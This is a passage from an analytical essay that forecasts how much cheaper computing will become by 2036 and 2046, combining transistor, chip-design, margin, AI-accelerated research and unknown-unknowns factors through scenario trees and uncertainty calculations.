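| Three times as much | Twice as much | 3.0-fold | 8.0-fold |

Physical work will delay these gains. According to Davidson and colleagues, factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but it may take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New manufacturing technology takes longer because ASML has to build the machines and chip makers have to install them. Hardware researchers also learn from physical experiments, which an AI can't speed up just by thinking faster. Suppose a GPU's 18-month design cycle consists of 12 months of design and checking and six months of making and testing the first chips.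 If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole cycle takes 7.2 months, which is only 2.5 times as fast.

Adding more AI researchers may help less than the model suggests for another reason. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that research can be split only so far among people working at the same time. A thousand copies of an AI engineer can propose a thousand changes to a process step, but most must then wait for results from the same test wafers. Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that AI research needs computing power for experiments. They also point out that better chips have long powered better design tools, so past trends already include some feedback of this kind.

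*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, but the result shows how much small amounts of automation in several fields could reinforce one another. Hardware would reach a limit before growth became infinite. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill see room for about a 100-fold improvement in the current paradigm, close to the 130-fold improvement in energy efficiency that remains in the central estimate by Ho and colleagues.

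A reasonable central estimate for the end of 2036 is an extra 1.4-fold gain, with a low case of no gain and a high case of 3-fold. The central estimate is not higher, despite how quickly the agents improved during 2026, because the chips on sale in 2036 will come from research that ended at least a year earlier. If AI keeps adding the same proportion of thinking for another decade, the same arithmetic gives a central estimate of 1.7-fold and a high case of 4.3-fold by 2046.

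These gains no longer count as unknown unknowns, and they belong under the current paradigm because transistors still do the arithmetic. A development leaves the unknown unknowns term once a forecaster has named it and estimated its likely effect, because otherwise the forecast would count it twice. A war over Taiwan, though already named, stays in the term until the forecaster estimates its probability and size, for example a 10% chance of a fivefold loss by 2036. After that, it needs its own scenario.

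### Sizing what remains

The record of past forecasts gives the most direct estimate. By the random-walk formula from Farmer and Lafond, the error of a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of 1.32 in logarithms. The ranges for the named sources already explain some of that. If the remaining errors are independent of them, the squares add up, so

unknown spread = √(total spread² − named spread²)

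1. Read the low and high cases for 2036 as the ends of 90% ranges. Together the named sources then have a standard deviation of about 0.70, including AI-accelerated research.
2. The remaining spread is √(1.32² − 0.70²) = 1.12.
3. That makes the 90% range a factor of 6.3 in each direction.

Without a separate estimate for AI-accelerated research, the same calculation would have given a factor of 6.8 for the unknown term. The total spread is 1.32 in both cases, so estimating one more development separately narrows the unknown term only slightly.

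This method assumes that forecasts of computing will miss by about as much as a simple trend did for the 53 technologies in the sample. Someone who has studied transistors and chip design should do better than a trend line, which is a reason to choose a smaller factor. But the mechanics also knew their subject, and a forecaster who reduces the term because it feels too large is repeating their mistake.

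Another approach is to count how often other technologies have made sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, including bridge spans, the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It calls a jump large if a single step brought at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the step was clearly outside the earlier trend. Twelve trends had at least one large, robust jump. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 a year per trend, or a 1% chance per decade. Because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, this rate is a loose upper bound.

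The definition works badly for a technology that already improves quickly. At 35% a year, 100 years of progress would be a gain of more than 10 trillion-fold, far beyond any known physical limit for transistors. Even the smaller jumps in the study, of 10 to 100 years, would mean at least a 20-fold gain. Including the robust jumps of that size raises the chance to roughly 1.4% per decade. A sudden threefold gain would matter a great deal to anyone buying chips, but it wouldn't count because it equals less than four years of progress.

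Prices may also jump less often than performance. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. AI Impacts gives another reason for low odds in a reply to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post. A broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere in the category is weak evidence of how often any one of them jumps. The count of jumps is therefore best used to check the upper tail. A spread of 1.12 gives a surprise gain of 20-fold or more about a 0.4% chance, below the 1.4% bound. The count can't check the lower tail, because AI Impacts didn't look for sudden losses.

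The remaining approach starts from expert ranges and widens them. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Seven internationally known engineering specialists also gave ranges that were too narrow when they predicted the height at which an embankment would collapse. Each range was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none did.

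If errors follow a normal distribution in logarithms, ranges that miss 20% of the time are too narrow by a factor of 1.8, and ranges that miss 50% of the time are too narrow by a factor of 3.4. Multiplying the 0.70 for the named sources by 1.8 gives a total of 1.27, almost the same as the 1.32 from past forecast errors, so the unknown term is again a factor of about 6. With the 3.4 correction, the unknown term would be a factor of about 44. This method assumes that forecasters of chip prices are as overconfident as the people in those experiments and haven't already widened their ranges to compensate.

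A factor of 6 therefore seems sensible for 2036. For 2046, the formula for past errors gives a total spread of 2.20, while the named sources alone give 0.95, so the unknown term grows to a factor of about 26.

| | Low end of 90% range | Central | High end of 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown unknowns, end of 2036 | 0.16-fold | 1.0-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Unknown unknowns, end of 2046 | 0.04-fold | 1.0-fold | 26-fold |

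### Whether such a forecast can be wrong

A forecast with a term for unforeseen events is still falsifiable if the forecaster publishes the size of the term in advance. Any outcome outside the final range then counts as a miss, even if the cause was a surprise such as a war. If the forecaster chose the size afterwards, the forecast would be unfalsifiable, because the forecaster could blame any miss on a surprise.

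One result can't show whether a 90% range is well calibrated, since one outcome in ten should fall outside it. Forecasters can test their calibration by making the same kind of forecast for several dates and several measures of price, then counting the misses. They can also use a scoring rule that gives a better score the more probability they assigned to what happened. Under such a rule, they can't consistently score well by making every range very wide. Doubling the spread of a normal distribution halves the probability density at its centre, so the wider forecast scores worse unless the outcome lies more than about 1.4 of the original standard deviations from the centre.

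Each named estimate can also be tested separately. If TSMC's A14 fits 5% more transistors into the same area instead of 20%, the transistor estimate was too high, even if an unexpected fall in memory prices makes the total correct.

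## Combining the four sources into one forecast

Multiplying the central estimates for all four sources gives a gain in FLOP per dollar of about 40-fold by the end of 2036 and 160-fold by the end of 2046. The starting value is 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so a buyer would get about 2.4 × 10^19 in 2036 and 10^20 in 2046. But some of the gains overlap and others depend on each other, so a forecaster can't just multiply whichever factors seem plausible.

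### Cotra's 144-fold estimate

Cotra's 2020 report has an appendix called "Room for improvements to silicon chips in the medium term", which lists gains that could arrive over about 20 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises them as

3 (transistors) × 6 (chip design) × 2 × 2 × 2 (cheaper hardware) = 144

A 144-fold gain over 20 years is 28% a year. Cotra's headline forecast, in which the price halves every 2.5 years, gives eight halvings in that time, or a 256-fold gain. The list falls short of this by a factor of 1.8. The forecast has computation becoming a million times cheaper by 2100, which is about 7,000 times the list's gain. In a passage quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra says that unforeseen improvements to silicon chips, or a switch to something like optical computing, might fill the gap. Cotra thought the price forecast was most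 solid up to about 2040, and also called it "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the report's numbers.

The factor of 6 for chip design is a factor of 2 for moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers times a factor of 3 for cheaper communication within the chip. The factor of 3 looks too high. Cotra put communication at 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost and expected it to come closer to the cost of arithmetic. If the two became equal, the total cost would fall only 1.7- to 2.5-fold, so a threefold fall would require communication to become cheaper than arithmetic.

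This factor also explains much of Cotra's disagreement with the XPT forecasters, whose halving time of 4.1 years gives a 29-fold gain over 20 years. Hadshar points out that the forecasters' question was about the retail price of widely used processors, so they had no reason to include improvements specific to machine learning. Without the factor of 6, Cotra's list gives a 24-fold gain, close to the forecasters' 29-fold.

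The three factors of 2 multiply to 8, but they apply only to hardware, and in Epoch AI's data-centre model they make computation 2.5 times cheaper. Replacing the 8 with 2.5 lowers Cotra's total from 144 to 45.

### Which gains can be multiplied

Two gains multiply if each would be just as large without the other. If a new process node lets a chip do 1.35 times as much work and a better layout adds 10%, the total gain is 1.35 × 1.1, or about 1.49, provided the 1.35 doesn't already include the better layout. Measured speeds of finished chips usually reflect both gains, so a forecaster who estimates the transistor gain from those speeds and then multiplies by a design gain counts some progress twice.

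Savings from slow innovation can start only once innovation slows, and they take about ten years to reach their full size. If innovation slows in 2038, a forecast for 2040 would therefore include only a small part of them.

A new paradigm's gain applies only to the share of costs it affects, so a device that cuts half the costs tenfold makes computation 1.8 times cheaper overall. If transistor chips become four times cheaper before the device launches, its tenfold advantage shrinks to 2.5-fold and the overall gain to 1.4-fold.

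The central estimates follow these rules:

| Source | Gain by end of 2036 | Gain by end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Chip design at a fixed number format | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Shorter numbers (16 bits to 4) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Savings once innovation slows | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Profit margins and shortages | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| New paradigms | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hardware research by AI | 1.4 | 1.7 |
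| Unknown unknowns | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Product | 39 | 160 |

The 20-year product of these estimates is close to Cotra's 144, but it includes a larger gain from chip design and a much smaller one from cheaper hardware.

The 35% baseline excludes the gain from shorter numbers, so a forecaster has to remove that gain from the product before comparing the two. The baseline also uses purchase prices, for which the margin gain is about 1.2-fold instead of 1.5-fold. These corrections reduce the 39-fold gain for 2036 to about 10-fold. That is half of the baseline's 20-fold, but within the middle half of the range that past forecast errors imply (8-fold to 49-fold). The 20-year gain without shorter numbers is 53-fold, compared with 400-fold for the baseline, and falls below the middle half of the 20-year range, which starts at about 90-fold. The central estimates therefore assume that transistor progress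 will slow around 2036 and that designers will find nothing else as good as tensor cores. A forecaster who doubts either assumption should expect a gain of more than 160-fold over 20 years.

### A scenario tree for 2026 to 2040

A single product assumes one date for the slowdown, although nobody knows when it will come. A scenario tree can include several possibilities. The forecaster works out the gain in each scenario and weights that gain by the scenario's probability. The example below uses round numbers, keeps the number format fixed, and covers the 14 years from the end of 2026.

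| Scenario | Calculation | Gain by end of 2040 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The trend continues | 1.35^14 | 67-fold | 35% |
| B. Progress slows after 2032 and hardware gets cheaper | 1.35^6 × 1.1^8 × 4 | 52-fold | 35% |
| C. As B, plus a new paradigm that is ten times better on half the costs | B × 1.8 | 94-fold | 10% |
| D. Progress slows and hardware gets no cheaper | 1.35^6 × 1.1^8 | 13-fold | 20% |

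The weights are judgements. Scenario A gets only 35% because the trend also depends on its inputs continuing to grow. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020, so at that pace an equivalent factory in 2040 would cost about $540 billion. If the cost grew 13% a year, a slower estimate, the factory would cost about $200 billion. It would also produce more chips, so each chip need not cost more, but few companies could finance such a factory.

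The other scenarios assume that progress drops suddenly to 10% a year, though a gradual decline may seem more natural. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* revisits an earlier claim that hardware trends tend to stop suddenly because of physical constraints. It reports that DRAM scaling slowed suddenly but then continued steadily at the lower rate, which resembles the assumption here more than it does a complete stop.

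To combine the scenarios, the forecaster raises each gain to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

67^0.35 × 52^0.35 × 94^0.10 × 13^0.20 ≈ 46

This is the weighted geometric mean, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication. It gives a 46-fold gain, or 31% a year.

Other averages are useful for other purposes. A developer who wants to know how much computation a fixed budget will buy on average should use the ordinary weighted average, which is a 54-fold increase. A buyer who needs a fixed amount of computation should average the prices instead, which gives 1/35 of today's price. Scenario D has only a fifth of the weight but accounts for more than half of that average price, so this buyer has the most reason to study how D could happen.

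Allowing a factor of three in each direction for unknown unknowns widens the forecast to a range from 15-fold to 137-fold. Judging by past forecasts, that factor covers only a little more than half of the likely surprises over 14 years. A 90% range for the surprises alone would need a factor of about 11. With the differences between the scenarios included, the whole forecast runs from about 3-fold to 650-fold.

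### Why A and B end close together

In scenario B, growth is 10% a year instead of 35% for eight years, which makes the gain smaller by a factor of (1.35 ÷ 1.1)^8, or 5.1. A fourfold drop in price makes up for most of this, so scenario A ends only 1.3 times higher. This is the pattern Heim described, in which hardware first gets better and then gets cheaper.

The agreement depends on the assumed factor of 4, which is generous. The high cases for slow innovation and profit margins multiply to about 4 by 2046 (2.2 × 1.8). With only the central 1.5-fold saving from slow innovation, B falls to 19-fold, less than a third of A.

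Even with a fourfold price reduction, the two scenarios stay close for only a few years, because owners can't keep extending the life of their chips and a seller can give up its profit only once. By the end of 2045, the price would have fallen 300-fold in scenario A but only 84-fold in scenario B. The figures for 2040 are therefore not evidence that a slowdown doesn't matter.

### Which inputs matter most

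The tree's average can be rewritten as a single formula:

average gain = 1.35^8.8 × 1.1^5.2 × 4^0.45 × 1.8^0.10

Across the scenarios, the forecast averages 8.8 fast years and 5.2 slow ones. Cheapening has a 45% probability and a new paradigm has a 10% probability. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay the same.

| Input | Lower value | Average gain | Higher value | Average gain |
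|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rate (35%) | 24% | 22-fold | 45% | 86-fold |
| Last fast year (2032) | 2029 | 31-fold | 2035 | 68-fold |
| Cheapening (4-fold) | 1.5-fold | 29-fold | 8-fold | 62-fold |
| Weight of A and D (35% and 20%) | 15% and 40% | 33-fold | 55% and 0% | 63-fold |
| Slow rate (10%) | 5% | 36-fold | 15% | 57-fold |
| New paradigm (tenfold on half the costs) | No gain | 43-fold | Tenfold on all costs | 54-fold |

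The growth rate before the slowdown affects the forecast most, although it seems the best known of these inputs. Both values in the table come from published data. The 24% rate is the past trend without tensor cores, and the 45% rate is Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025 in ordinary dollars. Research on whether designers can repeat a gain like tensor cores would therefore improve the forecast more than research on optical computers. New paradigms rank low partly because they have a weight of 10%. If a new paradigm cut all costs tenfold, the gain in scenario C would be about 520-fold.

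A sensitivity analysis can fail if its ranges are too narrow, as Cotra's model shows. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model implied that effective computation (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the actual factor was 10.7. Algorithmic progress, the input on which Cotra had spent the least time, accounts for a factor of 2.3 out of that threefold error, and the smaller errors all went in the same direction. Cotra tested how the result changed with different inputs, but still gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the 2026 median.

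### Double counting

A forecaster can use a trend or the gains from its causes, but should not multiply the two together. Scenario A's 67-fold gain already includes 14 years of better transistors and better designs, so multiplying it by the central transistor gain would count better transistors twice. The gain from shorter numbers can be multiplied in here only because the 35% baseline excludes it.

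One-time gains make this rule harder to apply. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* extends a trend of 1.4× a year to 2050, and some commenters thought it left out one-time gains such as a fall in Nvidia's margin. The post's author replied that much of Moore's law probably consists of such gains, and that people notice different ones at different times. If so, adding each newly noticed gain to the trend makes the forecast steadily more optimistic without justification.

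The same objection applies in reverse to removing tensor cores from the past trend. Tensor cores can't be introduced a second time, but something comparable might be, so a forecaster who removes every past surprise without allowing for new ones will underestimate future progress. The central estimates partly avoid this by including a separate gain from AI research, and the unknown unknowns term allows for the rest. The risk of underestimating is still one reason to take the baseline seriously when the product of the parts is lower.

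Counting chips instead of dollars can lead to a different kind of double counting. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* proposed multiplying the speed per square millimetre of silicon by the area of silicon that factories produce. The commenter expected the first to grow 1.2× a year and the second 1.3×, which together give 1.56×. That equals growth in FLOP per dollar only if total spending stays level, which would require each square millimetre to become 23% cheaper every year. The post's author expects no such fall because wafers are getting harder to make, and TSMC's recent prices support that view. Part of the 1.3× is therefore probably extra spending, which Cotra's formula counts separately.

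### Inputs that rise and fall together

The ranges for the four sources also need combining, and the width of the combined range depends on how closely the sources are linked. Multiplying all the low cases for 2036 gives a gain of 3.9-fold, and multiplying all the high cases gives about 380-fold. Those would be the ends of a 90% range only if every source did well or badly at the same time. If the sources are independent, the range is much narrower because good and bad results partly cancel.

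| Link between the sources | 90% range from the named sources | What remains for unknown unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12-fold to 124-fold | A factor of 6.3 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 6-fold to 240-fold | A factor of 3.3 |
| Perfect | 3.9-fold to 380-fold | Nothing |

The last column keeps the total uncertainty at the level that past forecast errors suggest, which gives a 90% range of about 4.5-fold to 350-fold for the whole forecast. If the named sources were perfectly correlated, their combined uncertainty alone would slightly exceed that total.

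Some links between the sources are positive, since better AI would help both transistors and chip design, and a war over Taiwan would damage both. Others are negative, because slow transistor progress makes new paradigms more likely, as well as cheapening through longer service lives and lower margins. Drawing each source independently from its range will therefore produce some impossible futures, such as one with new chip generations every year and ten-year service lives. The scenario tree prevents this because it includes cheapening only in branches with a slowdown.

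### Fixed halving times

Hobbhahn objected to Cotra's fixed halving times, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* similarly argues that the model's output showed no uncertainty about hardware prices, algorithms or spending because Cotra had entered a single guess for each.

Uncertainty about a growth rate compounds just as growth does. Suppose the price of computing is equally likely to halve every 2, 2.5 or 3.5 years. It would fall by a factor of 32, 16 or 7 after ten years, and by a factor of about 1,000, 256 or 52 after 20 years. The middle value is the same as in a forecast with a fixed halving time of 2.5 years, but the ratio between the extremes grows from about 4 to about 20.

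The post forecast halving times of three to four years, which would give a 32- to 102-fold gain over 20 years. It put the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%, but the trend since then has been closer to Cotra's rate. According to a reply to the post, more uncertainty makes both early and late dates for transformative AI more likely, so a wider range is not necessarily a more cautious forecast.

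Allowing the rate to change over time matters just as much. If scenario B's slowdown is equally likely to begin after 2029, 2032 or 2035, the gain is 28-fold, 52-fold or 96-fold respectively, rather than always 52-fold. The 96-fold figure is too high because it requires all the cheapening to happen within five years. A forecaster who draws the date at random should therefore make the cheapening smaller when fewer years remain.

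### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Experiments suggest that splitting an estimate into factors helps when the quantity is extreme and uncertain. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated a quantity either directly or by multiplying several parts. Splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, and splitting again helped when the values were extreme and uncertain.

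The price of computing only partly fits that description. A figure like 10^19 FLOP per dollar is so extreme that few people could guess it directly, but a forecaster with a starting price and a growth rate can extrapolate instead. The experiments are therefore better evidence for splitting a question with no past trend to extrapolate, such as how much an optical computer would save, than for replacing an 18-year price record with a list of causes.

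Splitting also changes how likely an event seems. Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so listing the ways something could happen makes it seem more likely, and listing the alternatives makes it seem less likely. In one of their tests, people estimated what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of the person's own phone number. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

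For example, a 5% chance for each of the eight new paradigms seems modest, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%, above even the highest base rate of 27% per decade. Estimating the chance that any new paradigm succeeds first, and then dividing it among the candidates, guards against overestimating the total. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the judged parts sometimes added up to more than the whole and sometimes to less. Comparing the parts with the whole is therefore safer than reducing every estimate by a fixed amount.

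*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how many scenarios make forecasts like the tree above most precise. More scenarios add detail, but the forecaster must estimate more gains and weights, often from the same evidence. Splitting scenario C into one branch for each new paradigm would add seven guesses to a part that barely affects the tree's average.

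### When to use the plain trend

Over five years, the plain trend is usually the better choice. It gives a 4.5-fold gain, while the central estimates for transistors and repeatable design improvements give 2.5-fold. That gap is small compared with the trend's 90% range of 1.2-fold to 17-fold, so splitting is unlikely to improve the forecast enough to justify the extra work. The trend is also better when a forecaster knows little about chips, because estimates for the parts would be guesses, while the trend is at least based on data.

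The choice matters a great deal over 20 years. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training systems to grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. It calculates that once AI budgets stop growing, repeating that growth would take about 22 years at a price trend of 1.4× a year. The product of the central estimates, without shorter numbers, grows only 22% a year, and at that rate it would take 38 years.

Forecasters can combine the forecasts from the parts and the trend. Armstrong and Collopy, in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies and found that combining statistical forecasts with judgement generally improves accuracy when the experts know the field and the data have a strong trend. Both conditions hold for computing. For 2036, the parts give a 10-fold gain and the trend gives a 20-fold gain, both at a fixed number format and in purchase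 prices. These are two estimates of the same gain, so averaging them doesn't count any progress twice. Their geometric mean is about 14-fold.
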